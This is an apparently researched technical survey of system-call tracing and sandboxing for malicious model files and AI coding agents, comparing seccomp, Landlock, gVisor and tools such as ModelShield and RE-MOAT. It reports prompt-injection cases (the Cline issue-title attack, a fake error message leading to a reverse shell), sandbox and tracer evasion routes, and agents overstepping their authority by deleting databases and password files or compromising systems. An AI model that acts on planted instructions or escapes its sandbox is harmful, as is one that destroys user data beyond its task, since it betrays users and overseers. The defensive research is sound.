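2  execve("/bin/bash", ["bash", "-c", "pytest tests/test_login.py"]) = 0
3  execve("/usr/bin/pytest", ["pytest", "tests/test_login.py"]) = 0
4  openat("/home/ana/app/tests/test_login.py", O_RDONLY) = 3
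```

The harness makes the first system call, and the new process makes the rest. The kernel applies the permissions of Ana's account, as if she had typed the command herself, and has no record that a model wrote it. The harness then adds the command's output to the model's next input, and the model either generates another action request or finishes.

The command's text doesn't determine all the system calls that follow. The test file in line 4 contains Python code, which can start other programs or open network connections when pytest runs it. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that an agent's own log may omit what such scripts and child processes do, because the log covers only the components that report to it. A monitor in the kernel, by contrast, records every action but not its purpose, so according to *AgentSight* (2025) it can't distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one.

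The model usually runs on a company's servers, while its commands run on the user's laptop, so monitoring the model server would show nothing wrong when an agent deletes the user's files.

### Why a short allowlist no longer works

The allowlists that Digregorio and colleagues built for model runtimes could be short because the framework makes nearly all the system calls. The same is largely true of a plain text generator. Someone may trick it into writing something false or dangerous, but its server still only sends the text back over the network.

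Users expect a coding agent to edit files, install packages, start programs and download documentation. According to *Sandlock* (2026), a single task may involve installing packages, running tests, fetching web pages and executing freshly written Python dozens of times a minute. There is also no typical mixture of these actions to learn. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the shell commands agents run vary substantially with the kind of work, and that tasks involving research add many web requests. *AgentLoupe* (2026) notes that even the same request leads to a different set of system actions each time.

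Someone could still write a short allowlist that lets an agent start any program, write anywhere in the project, and connect to the usual package sites. But that list would also allow the five calls that steal a private key, if they sent the key to one of those sites. A tighter list would have to change as the work proceeds. *Sandlock* gives the example of installing JavaScript packages and then testing them. The installation has to use the network and write to the package folder, but the tests should be able to do neither.

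Many users instead list commands that the agent must not run. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,731 such denylists from GitHub, containing 13,332 rules, and found that they often fail to block the operations they target. For instance, a rule against `rm` doesn't stop a one-line Python program from deleting the same file.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a case in which fixed rules were both too permissive and too strict. An agent was given a tool that checked the format of a code change, as it was supposed to, but also deleted a file of group passwords. An existing set of hand-written rules allowed the tool to run because nothing in the request looked wrong. The same rules blocked seven harmless requests, including some to run Python scripts and edit source files.

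### Planted instructions, mistakes and overreach

An agent may make a harmful call because someone has planted instructions in the material it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and outside documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the planted ones.

In December 2025 the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up a separate agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. It ran Anthropic's Claude and could execute shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and its title went straight into the model's prompt. The security researcher adnanthekhan found this flaw and, in *Clinejection*, reports testing it in a copy of the repository. In every attempt, a title that posed as an error message got the agent to install a package, and the package manager then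 ran a script in it that the model had never read.

The sorting agent couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache with the job that built Cline's nightly releases, and that job held the tokens for publishing new versions. An attacker could tamper with the cache and wait for the job to use it. The developers removed the agent on 9 February 2026, more than five weeks after the first private report and only after the researcher had published the flaw. While replacing the tokens, they deleted the wrong one. Eight days later somebody used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another agent.

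*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, reports that this version was available for about eight hours and contained no malicious code. It isn't certain that the publisher got the token through a planted title. The researcher found signs that someone had tampered with the cache from 31 January and considered the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it.

Malicious instructions can look harmless. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a repository contained ordinary set-up steps and no malicious code. One step failed on purpose, and its error message gave a command to fix it. That command fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it, which opened a reverse shell. An agent that competently follows instructions and recovers from errors would run the command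 without detecting anything unusual.

An agent can also do damage by mistake, with no attacker involved. In 2026 an agent in Cursor erased the PocketOS production database during a migration, along with the backup on the same volume. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and a 2025 incident in which Replit's agent destroyed more than 1,200 records. It treats both as overreach, meaning that the agent did more than its user had authorized. Mistakes and overreach overlap. An agent might delete a live database by mistake, believing it to be a test copy, or overreach by knowingly deleting it to finish the migration, and the system calls can be identical in both cases.

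Qu and colleagues measured overreach in about 7,500 runs of harmless tasks on four products. In one task, the user asked the product to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the project's passwords. Three of the four products deleted that file. The choice of product mattered more than the choice of model. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

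The most serious documented case of overreach is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models went beyond their assigned tasks during internal cybersecurity tests and also compromised some of the company's own systems.

Clear instructions help with some of these causes. In Qu and colleagues' paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, and overstepped in 17.1% of tests when the prompt did not. But users rarely write such a statement, and a planted instruction may override it. A limit that the operating system enforces applies whatever the cause.

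### How agent products confine commands

*ClawLess* (2026) argues that system calls are a good place to limit agents, since agents still depend on them. The table compares the sandboxes that three products put around shell commands on a user's own machine. It draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Terminal*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
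|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Which addresses they can reach | None until the user approves a domain | None | A built-in list of development sites, plus the user's own |
| When the product asks a person | Before connecting to a new domain or rerunning a blocked command without the sandbox | Before writing outside the project or using the network | When a command fails in the sandbox or needs full access |
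| Linux mechanism | bubblewrap | bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock and seccomp |
| macOS mechanism | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |

Bubblewrap and Landlock restrict which files a Linux process can reach, and Seatbelt is the macOS equivalent. The table shows default settings, except that the Claude Code column assumes the user has turned the sandbox on. All three products let users loosen the limits or skip the questions. Cursor's page describes network access as blocked by default but also lists the built-in set of sites as part of the default setting, so "blocked" probably refers to all other sites.

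The products let commands write to the project folder, except to files that could later run code. Codex can't write to `.git`, where a project keeps its history and settings. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to Git's configuration and to hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Without these restrictions, a sandboxed command could leave a script that runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer uses Git.

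Reading is much less restricted. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole disk, including private keys. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name the files themselves. Cursor's sandbox also allows reading across the file system, although users can hide chosen files. Both sandboxes therefore rely mainly on the network limits to prevent data theft.

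The sandbox may also not cover everything the agent does. In Claude Code, it applies to shell commands but not to helper programs that the harness starts or to the built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow separate permission rules. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Programs outside the sandbox can also be a way around it. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports eight flaws in seven coding agents that let a repository's own Git settings run commands outside the sandbox.

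Asking a person for approval is a weak safeguard if it happens too often. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how Cursor's users stopped reading approval requests carefully as the requests increased. Sandboxed agents stop 40% less often, because they can run most commands without asking. That figure measures convenience and is only indirect evidence that people pay more attention to the remaining requests. The person also sees the command but not necessarily what it will run, and in the Mozilla demonstration the command looked like routine set-up. In some modes, no person decides. Codex can send requests to a reviewing agent, and Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier.

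### Why permitted channels remain the main exposure

Limits on which files and network addresses an agent can reach prevent the simplest thefts, but they can't block the sites, credentials and project files it needs for its work.

Cursor's built-in list of approved sites includes GitHub, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, Docker's store of container images, and every address under `googleapis.com`. Outsiders can open accounts and upload files at many of these. Hostile code can therefore use an attacker's access token to send stolen data to an approved address, as the models in the JFrog campaign did at Hugging Face. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can create such a leak. Anthropic's proxy filters connections by the hostname that the program supplies and by default doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to reach an unapproved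 host under an approved name.

Code also comes in from the same sites. Installing a package often runs the package's own scripts, which a stranger may have written. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company, in its own use of Codex, allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This limits where data can go, but a hostile package from an expected registry would still get through. A private mirror that holds only reviewed packages and refuses uploads would be safer in both directions, though the agent would have to wait whenever it needed something new.

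An agent that publishes code needs a token, and the local kernel can't distinguish a request to publish a fix from one to publish malware. Claude Code has an optional feature that gives commands a placeholder for the token, which a proxy replaces with the real one only in requests to chosen hosts. A hostile script then can't copy the token, but it can still use it at those hosts for anything the token permits. Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts work. Removing them is the safest option when the agent only writes code and a person publishes it.

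An attack can leave the sandbox through the repository, because the agent's job is to change files that other programs will run. A sandbox can protect Git's hooks, but it can't forbid edits to tests or build scripts without making the agent useless, and the developer may then run those files with full permissions. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) presents a stricter design that checks the actual file behind every requested name and confines every program the agent starts. The design contained 72 of 74 attacks, but it broke three of the seven ordinary workflows in the evaluation, including those that needed to create processes or a separate Python environment.

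*Sandlock* proposes dividing a task into stages so that no stage both reads untrusted material and has network access. Codex's cloud version similarly installs software first and then, by default, takes the agent offline. This approach suits tasks whose needs are known in advance. It suits debugging less well, because an agent may discover halfway through that it needs another package or a web page about an error.

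Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer instead tries to judge each call by its purpose. It pauses a system call before the kernel carries it out. If no fixed rule or earlier decision covers the call, a second language model uses the user's task and the agent's stated reasons to decide whether the call is necessary and safe. A refused call fails with an ordinary permission error, so the agent can carry on with the rest of its work. Pausing the call first matters because a later response may not prevent the damage. A rival tool monitoring the format checker described above correctly identified the deletion and killed the process, but the password file was already gone.

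The AgentBouncer evaluation covered 340 attacks, combining each of 85 harmful goals with four routes: planted instructions, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and hostile code in a repository's tests. AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% without protection to 10.59%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The checks added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task. One existing defence stopped roughly as many attacks, but with it the agent could finish only about 1% of its tasks.

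These results are much better than those of fixed rules, but 36 of the 340 attacks still worked. The second model considers the reasons the agent gives, and an attacker who can plant instructions may also influence those reasons. If the machine holds a valuable publishing token, it would be safer to remove the token as well.

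## How well does watching system calls reveal a malicious model?

An attacker can disguise how a model file runs code, but the code still has to make system calls to read a private key or start a program. Ali and Case tested whether tracing these calls detects malicious models better than scanning the file. They gathered 29 published ways of getting a malicious model past scanners. Fifteen replace a function that scanners look for with a less familiar one that does the same job, ten use compression or unusual packaging, and four are the TensorAbuse attacks. Their tool, ModelShield, runs each model and traces its system calls. It detected all 29, while the best of four static scanners, which read a file without running it, detected 19.

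The first 25 variants all carried the same payload, which read a private key. The test therefore shows that disguising a payload doesn't prevent detection once the code runs, but it doesn't show that ModelShield can detect 29 kinds of harm.

### ptrace and eBPF

Linux has two main ways to trace another process's system calls. The first is the debugging call `ptrace`, which lets a monitor stop a process each time it enters or leaves the kernel, read the call's number and arguments, follow any pointers, and let the process continue. The standard tool strace works this way, as does RE-MOAT, which Digregorio and colleagues built to enforce their allowlists. Each stop makes the processor switch from the model's process to the monitor and back, which slows down a load that makes thousands of calls. Hostile code can also detect `ptrace` and hide its malicious behavior while it is being traced.

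The second is eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. The kernel checks that each program is safe, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the start or end of a system call. The program copies the details into a buffer for the monitor to read later, so the traced process doesn't have to wait. Ali and Case chose eBPF for ModelShield partly because the traced process can't detect it. The main weakness of eBPF is that a burst of calls can fill the buffer faster than the monitor empties it, so the monitor loses some records. The kernel also limits the size and memory use of eBPF programs, so ModelShield does most of its analysis outside the kernel.

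Digregorio and colleagues accepted the slower method because they were scanning files. They recommend a faster mechanism for guarding a live server.

### Which code made the call?

A monitor can learn from the kernel which process and thread made a call, but not which line of Python led to it. If a process opens `/proc/cpuinfo` during `torch.load`, the process, thread and arguments can be the same whether a numerical library or a payload made the call. Thread pools make the source harder to identify because the same thread may do unrelated jobs in turn. A payload can also start a child process, which has a new process ID.

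Researchers have built four tools that handle this problem differently.

| Tool | Phases it watches | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Loading | Any of a few calls, such as `socket`, `connect`, `execve` and `chmod`, or certain Python functions |
| DynaHug | Loading | An unusual number of calls of some type |
| RE-MOAT | Loading and inference | Any action missing from the allowlist for that phase |
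| ModelShield | Loading and inference | Any of 195 harmful sequences of actions |

ModelTracer, the tool Casey and colleagues used in 2024, does not identify where a system call came from. It therefore flagged models for harmless IPv6 tests run by the libraries, and most of its alarms were false.

DynaHug treats the libraries' system calls as part of normal behavior. Nambiar and colleagues took the 2,000 most-liked PyTorch models for one task, such as text generation, loaded them in a container and counted how often each system call occurred. They used most of these counts to train a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around harmless examples and flags anything outside it. It doesn't need malicious examples, which are scarce.

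DynaHug's system-call counts contain no file paths or network addresses, so it cannot distinguish opening a private key from opening a vocabulary file. It has to rely on side effects, and the most useful counts for recognizing malicious models were those of `set_robust_list`, `clone` and `futex`, which a process uses to start and coordinate threads or child processes. A payload that ran inside the existing Python process would probably be harder to detect. Adding the order of calls raised false alarms from 1 to 33 among 2,025 harmless models.

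RE-MOAT first imports the libraries and prepares the devices, then signals its tracer just before and just after it calls the framework. The tracer monitors only the period between the two signals. It checks every action in that period against the same short allowlist, whether the action comes from the framework or the model, so an attacker gains nothing by reusing the framework's own functions. Digregorio and colleagues tested 31 example attacks, including versions of TensorAbuse and exploits for eight published flaws in Keras and PyTorch. RE-MOAT detected all of them without any change to its lists.

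ModelShield labels system calls with a lifecycle phase, such as model loading. It replaces framework functions such as `torch.load` with wrappers that record the current thread's number and the phase in a table shared with the kernel. When that thread makes a system call, an eBPF program looks up the number and attaches the label. If the thread starts another thread or process, a second eBPF program copies the label to it. With the fake Qwen2 model, these labels linked a shell's outgoing connection to a model load several processes earlier.

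Ali and Case describe this as separating the model's behaviour from noise. It does exclude activity unrelated to the load, but every call that `torch.load` makes gets the same label, whether it comes from a payload or from PyTorch reading the file. ModelShield has to tell these apart by their pattern, much as RE-MOAT does with its allowlist. ModelShield's pattern for key theft, for example, matches the sequence of calls in the theft trace shown earlier.

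### Matching a stolen key by its size

The order of the calls isn't enough to identify theft, so ModelShield also compares how much data the process reads and sends.

Suppose a process reads a 3,243-byte private key and later sends 4,324 bytes to another machine. The sizes suggest that the process sent the key in Base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters (3,243 ÷ 3 × 4 = 4,324). In hexadecimal, which uses two characters for each byte, the key would take up 6,486 bytes.

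ModelShield takes these sizes from the values that the kernel returns, because a process may request 4,096 bytes and receive only 3,243. It accepts a range of sizes because extra text, such as the headers of a web request, may surround the key. A wider range catches more disguised transfers of the key, but it also matches more unrelated transfers that happen to be a similar size. Sending the key in several small pieces could defeat the comparison.

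### Results on a shared set of models

Two of the teams tested their tools on a dataset from *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). It contains 252 harmless pickle-based models and 84 malicious files. The harmless models were made with 16 libraries, and each was downloaded at least 100 times a month. Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the PickleBall team built the other two to get past scanners.

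The team created the dataset to test PickleBall, a loader that doesn't trace system calls. PickleBall analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions a genuine model of that type needs, and blocks all others during loading. If a file refers to an unlisted function, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it, so a harmless model with an unused reference can still load. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, blocked all 84 malicious ones, and added about 2.6% to loading time. An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

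The table gives the results from both later tests. "False" means harmless files that a tool flagged, and "missed" means malicious files that it did not flag. A dash means the team did not test the tool.

| Tool | False, Ali and Case (of 252) | Missed (of 84) | False, Digregorio and colleagues (of 254) | Missed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Static scanners** | | | | |
| ModelScan | 16 | 9 | 16 | 7 |
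| PickleScan | 16 | 5 | – | – |
| ModelAudit | 91 | 2 | – | – |
| Fickling | 252 | 82 | 96 | 0 |
| **Restricted loaders** | | | | |
| PickleBall | 51 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | – | – | 96 | 0 |
| **Tools that trace system calls** | | | | |
| ModelTracer | – | – | 1 | 38 |
| DynaHug | 252 | 0 | – | – |
| RE-MOAT | – | – | 0 | 21 |
| ModelShield | 0 | 37 | – | – |

The totals differ because Digregorio and colleagues removed three malicious files that work only on Windows, moved one mislabelled file to the harmless group, and found an extra harmless file in the published dataset. For the restricted loaders, a "false" result means the loader refused a harmless model. `weights_only` is designed to refuse a file that contains a whole model object.

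The two results for Fickling, which analyses the instructions in a pickle file, are hard to reconcile. Ali and Case report that it couldn't read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. In their results, it flagged every harmless file and almost no malicious ones. That is worse than guessing, so they may have counted these failures as wrong answers for both harmless and malicious files. The other team may have used Fickling's option to check a pickle while it loads.

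This dataset probably overstates how well static scanners work, because scanners had already found most of its malicious files and their developers have had time to add rules for them. Of the 41 malicious public models that ModelShield found, ModelScan detected only 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. But this comparison favours ModelShield, which scores 100% because the sample consists of its own detections.

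### Is a payload that only prints text malicious?

ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Ali and Case examined each one.

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The payload only printed text | 16 |
| A needed package was missing | 5 |
| The payload wrote a file somewhere unimportant | 4 |
| The payload worked only on Windows | 4 |
| The payload failed because of an error or a missing file | 4 |
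| The code did something else harmless, such as opening a debugger | 3 |
| The dataset's label was wrong | 1 |

ModelShield initially missed 37 files. Five of them needed packages that were missing, and ModelShield caught these once the researchers installed the packages, leaving 32 misses. In none of the 37 cases did ModelShield see a harmful sequence of calls and fail to recognize it. That is reassuring about its patterns, but a user would still have received no warning about a Windows payload.

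RE-MOAT initially missed 21 files. Digregorio and colleagues then relabelled all 21 as harmless, which reduced its misses to zero. Eighteen of them did little more than print a message. The other three contained a syntax error, compiled code without running it, or tried to run a missing script.

The researchers argue that printing a message does nothing to the computer, and that running Python code isn't in itself an attack, because pickle already allows it. RE-MOAT can detect writes to the screen, but the researchers chose to permit them. Most earlier work counts files that run code to print a message as malicious, because they make the loader run code that no model needs.

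The relabelling is reasonable for someone who has just loaded one of these files, since nothing bad has happened. A site that hosts models has more reason to object, because the uploader, having shown that the file can run code, could replace the message with a harmful command in the next version. The relabelling also makes other tools look worse. ModelScan's false alarms rose from 16 to 35, although it had correctly found hidden code in the 19 additional files.

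RE-MOAT flagged 59 of the original 84 files, and ModelShield flagged 47, or 52 with the missing packages installed. Their results were therefore closer than "37 misses" and "no misses" suggest. The four files that wrote something unimportant, such as `test.txt`, account for more than half of the remaining seven-file gap. RE-MOAT flagged them because its allowlist doesn't cover those writes, whereas ModelShield had no pattern for them.

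### Why DynaHug did well in one test and badly in another

In their own tests, Nambiar and colleagues trained a separate version of DynaHug for each of three tasks. For text generation, it wrongly flagged 1 of 2,025 harmless models and missed 14 of 2,025 malicious ones. Out of about 2,000 harmless models for each of the other two tasks, it wrongly flagged 28 for text classification and 18 for feature extraction (turning text into numbers for other programs).

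However, almost all the malicious models were artificial. The team inserted 84 payloads into harmless models to make about 2,000 test files per task, so many files contained the same attack. DynaHug caught all 25 real malicious models for text generation and all 4 for text classification, but only 13 of 17 for feature extraction. In a smaller test, it raised false alarms on 4 of 200 harmless text-generation models, a much higher rate than 1 in 2,025.

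In Ali and Case's test, DynaHug flagged all 336 files, including every harmless one. They explain that it had learned only from text-generation models, so models for other tasks and from other libraries looked abnormal. That is probably part of the reason, but they also found that it gave every file in a second test, including a harmless PyTorch model, the same score. Something common to all the files, such as the machine or the installed software, may therefore have looked abnormal.

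Nambiar and colleagues warn that system-call traces vary with the software environment and the available hardware, so they used a fixed container. Ali and Case don't mention retraining DynaHug on their own machines. Their result therefore shows little about how well a retrained version would work, but it suggests that users can't simply copy the trained detector to another machine.

### Why rare malware makes false alarms matter

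When malicious files are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is low. In their scan of Hugging Face, Digregorio and colleagues found about 30 malicious files per 100,000. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless files, as ModelTracer did in their comparison, would raise about 400 false alarms on the other 99,970. Even if it caught all 30 malicious files, only 30 of its 430 alarms, or 7%, would be correct. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 70 hours.

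The next table shows the same calculation for other rates from the tests above. It assumes that every detector catches all 30 malicious files, which favors the detectors.

| False-positive rate | Source of the rate | False alarms per 100,000 files | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | DynaHug, text generation | 49 | 38% |
| 0.4% | ModelTracer | 400 | 7% |
| 1.4% | DynaHug, text classification | 1,400 | 2% |
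| 6.3% | ModelScan | 6,300 | 0.5% |

ModelTracer's 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 254 files, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. But Casey and colleagues found a similar rate in a much larger scan, with 72 false alarms in 12,973 models (0.55%).

Ali and Case had the same problem when they ran the static scanners on 10,000 public models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, only eight of which were malicious.

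### What zero false alarms can establish

ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files. This rules out a very high false-positive rate, but not one that would be troublesome on a large site. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.4% would still have about a 36% chance (0.996^252) of raising no false alarms on 252 files. After no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here that limit is 1.2%, or 1,200 false alarms per 100,000 harmless files.

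The 252 files also aren't fully independent, because they come from only 16 libraries and models from the same library tend to make the same calls. All the models were fairly popular, so the test reveals less about the unfinished or badly packaged models that are common on Hugging Face.

The evidence for RE-MOAT is stronger. Digregorio and colleagues used it to scan 77,974 files, and all 23 that it flagged were malicious. By the same rule, its false-positive rate for loading files of this kind is probably below about 4 per 100,000. The result doesn't cover inference or models that needed extra packages. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models with ModelShield but don't say how many of its alarms they rejected, so their scan doesn't give a similar figure.

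### Why the miss rate remains unknown

The RE-MOAT scan can support a low false-positive rate, but it doesn't show that the detector misses few malicious models. Measuring the miss rate on public models requires examining the ones the detector didn't flag, and nobody has checked the other 77,951 files in the scan by hand.

Ali and Case partly checked how often ModelShield misses malicious models, using the eight they had found in a static scan of 10,000. ModelShield missed three of the eight (38%), two because the models crashed the framework before their payloads ran. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The check also included only malicious models that at least one static scanner had recognized.

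They also gave GPT-5.5 the traces of 10,000 models that ModelShield had judged harmless. It found one whose payload started another program, `touch`, which creates an empty file or changes a file's date. The researchers added a pattern for this behaviour, making 195 patterns in total, and included the model in their list of 41. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, once confidently identifying an ordinary search for Python modules as hidden code.

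### What tracing can miss

A tracer records only what a model does during the test. A payload may run only on a certain date, with a particular input or on a machine that looks valuable. ModelShield tries to trigger such behaviour with a generated input of the right type, such as a random image for an image classifier, but it can't try every input. Nambiar and colleagues tested one delayed payload, one that downloaded its harmful part later, one with disguised code and one that checked for a virtual machine. DynaHug detected all four, but this is limited evidence because the payloads all used the same Python package to run commands. None of the tools could detect a payload that stayed inactive until after the scan had ended.

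Watching only the loading phase can also miss attacks. In Ali and Case's list, 19 of the 41 malicious models acted in the execution phase. The true number may be lower because that count includes the fake Qwen2 model, whose payload started during loading.

Missing packages can hide a payload without any effort by the attacker, because the program stops before the harmful code runs. Digregorio and colleagues excluded 10,815 files, or 12% of those they collected, mainly for this reason. Excluding the files was better than calling them safe, but a site would still have to decide whether to host them. ModelShield keeps five ready-made sets of software that together cover the frameworks of 99.8% of the models in its scan, but not every package that a model might import.

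Tracing system calls also doesn't reveal what the GPU computes. Ali and Case list no GPU in their test machines, so a payload designed to run only when a GPU is present would probably have stayed inactive in their tests. The reported false-positive rates may also not hold on machines with GPUs, because loading a model there involves many additional driver calls.

A tracer can also miss operations that don't use the calls it watches. ModelShield's list covers the usual calls for files, networks and processes, but not io_uring. The developers could add the calls that set up io_uring and submit its batches of requests, but recovering each request would take more work. An allowlist can flag an unfamiliar call even if the call's purpose is unknown, unless the tool's mapping of calls to actions classes it as harmless. A payload may also be able to change its own process's memory without making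 any call.

Digregorio and colleagues knew of no public model that tried to evade this kind of analysis, and RE-MOAT has no defences against such attempts. Attackers have had little reason to try while most sites rely on static scanners, but they could start if tracing became common.

### How long the scans take

ModelShield is slower than a static scanner because it has to load and run the model. Ali and Case measured these times per model, not including downloads.

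| Tool | Median | 90% finished within |
|---|---|---|
| Fickling | 0.06 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| PickleScan | 0.07 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| ModelScan | 2.3 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| ModelAudit | 2.5 seconds | 11 seconds |
| DynaHug | 3.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| ModelShield | 12.3 seconds | 35.5 seconds |

DynaHug's time covers only loading, while ModelShield's includes inference. ModelShield skips files larger than 5 gigabytes and stops after 300 seconds, so the figures are of little use for judging the largest language models.

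RE-MOAT isn't in the table, and its figures aren't directly comparable because they measure time added to the normal running time. On a laptop, preparation added 0.1 to 2.3 seconds and tracing added up to about 3.2 seconds on average, depending on the framework and phase.

At its average speed, one copy of ModelShield can process about 4,850 models a day, so it would need almost two years to scan the 3.27 million repositories that Malspark examined, even if each contained only one model. A hundred copies could do it in about a week. Ali and Case recommend also using static scanners, which can find code that never runs during a test. A site could also send a file for tracing when a static scanner crashes or hangs, as ModelAudit did on three of the 41 malicious models.

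## How far can system calls be restricted before the workload breaks?

Tracing finds a malicious model only if its payload runs during the test. An operator can also restrict what a model process can do, to limit the damage from an undetected payload. Linux has several mechanisms for this, each of which checks a different part of a request. The part it checks determines how much it can block without also blocking something the model needs.

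### Seccomp

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before carrying out each system call a process makes. According to Kerrisk, the filter receives the call's number, the processor interface in use, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as plain numbers. It can allow the call, make it fail with an error, or kill the process. A process can't remove a filter after installing it.

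A filter can tell from a flag in a system call's numeric arguments whether a process wants to open a file for reading or for writing. It can't tell whether the file is a vocabulary file or a private key, because it sees only a pointer to the path. The filter also has to check which processor interface the call uses, because modern x86 processors accept three sets of call numbers and an attacker could otherwise make a forbidden call using its number from another set.

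Filters that forbid only a few calls are easy to get around. *Seccomp-BPF*, from rahalkar.dev, gives an example filter meant to prevent data theft, which lets a process use `write` only on its standard output and error streams. The filter allows every other call, so an attacker could send the data with `sendto` instead.

An allowlist closes that gap, but the calls it permits may be all an attacker needs. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* includes a sample allowlist of 54 calls for a program that only answers web requests with a fixed line of text. The list contains every call in the key-theft trace and in a typical reverse shell.

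*Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) explains why container profiles commonly allow `execve`. Container software installs the filter before it starts the container's program, and starting the program takes an `execve` call. The filter keeps no record of earlier calls, so it can't allow `execve` once and then block it. Once the program is running, it can install a second filter that blocks `execve`.

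Seccomp adds little delay. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) reports that a very simple system call took 166 nanoseconds without seccomp and 217 with it. At 51 extra nanoseconds each, the 12 million calls in the vision transformer's training run would take about 0.6 seconds longer. The paper also reports that seccomp raised the 90th-percentile response times of nine ordinary servers by between 0.1% (the web server Nginx) and 9.9% (Lighttpd, another web server). None of the nine ran a model, and there seems to be no published measurement of seccomp on a model server.

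### Landlock, namespaces and dropped privileges

Landlock lets an unprivileged process give up access to files. The process lists the folders it will need and what it will do in them, and the kernel refuses everything else. Unlike seccomp, Landlock acts after the kernel has worked out which file a path refers to, so it can let the process read a vocabulary file but not a key file. It checks a file when the process opens it, so descriptors that the process already holds keep working.

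Landlock's network rules, added in Linux 6.7, are weaker. In that version, they cover only TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, and identify a connection by its port number. They can let a process connect to port 443, which encrypted websites use, but can't limit it to one company's server.

Namespaces limit which files and network connections a process can see. A process whose file namespace contains only the Python installation and the model's folder can't open the user's private key, because no path leads to it. If its network namespace has no outside connection, it can't use any system call to reach another machine directly. Isolating the network this way is more dependable than forbidding network calls one by one, but it doesn't cover descriptors passed in from outside or a volume shared with another container.

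Linux also divides root's powers into separate privileges, such as the right to mount file systems, and a process can drop those it doesn't need. The `no_new_privs` setting stops a process from gaining privileges when it starts another program. An ordinary user's process must turn this setting on before installing a seccomp filter.

These controls do less against kernel exploitation, because the process still uses the host's kernel. User namespaces can even increase the risk, because they let an ordinary account act as root inside a private area and reach kernel code it couldn't otherwise reach. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this access made a flaw in the kernel's packet-filtering code, CVE-2026-23111, exploitable, and that most desktop systems and many server versions let ordinary accounts create user namespaces by default. An operator can confine the model with namespaces and still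 block the model's process from creating new ones.

### gVisor and small virtual machines

In gVisor, a helper called Gofer passes file requests to the host, according to *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025). gVisor's sentry handles most other system calls itself, so it has to imitate Linux closely enough for ordinary software to run.

*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compares an ordinary container with gVisor on 74,379 coding tasks of the kind used to train agents. The pass rate was 86.78% in the ordinary container. In gVisor it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the differences they found, which included a missing call for copying data between files. A fault in gVisor's version of `poll`, which waits for activity on descriptors, had also kept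 one program using 96.6% of a processor core while idle.

gVisor's slightly higher final score doesn't mean that it runs Linux programs better than Linux does. On one set of 1,632 tasks it beat the ordinary container by three percentage points, probably because of unreliable tests, and on another set of 7,046 it was still almost one point behind. The tasks also used no GPU. For models on NVIDIA cards, gVisor depends on its command proxy, which *Steerability via constraints* (2026) calls experimental and behind NVIDIA's driver versions.

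The closest figures for performance overhead are for agents. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection and 20–40% overhead to sequential file reads. The slower reads hardly mattered because the language model ran on a cloud provider's servers. They could matter more for a model server, which loads weights mostly through sequential reads.

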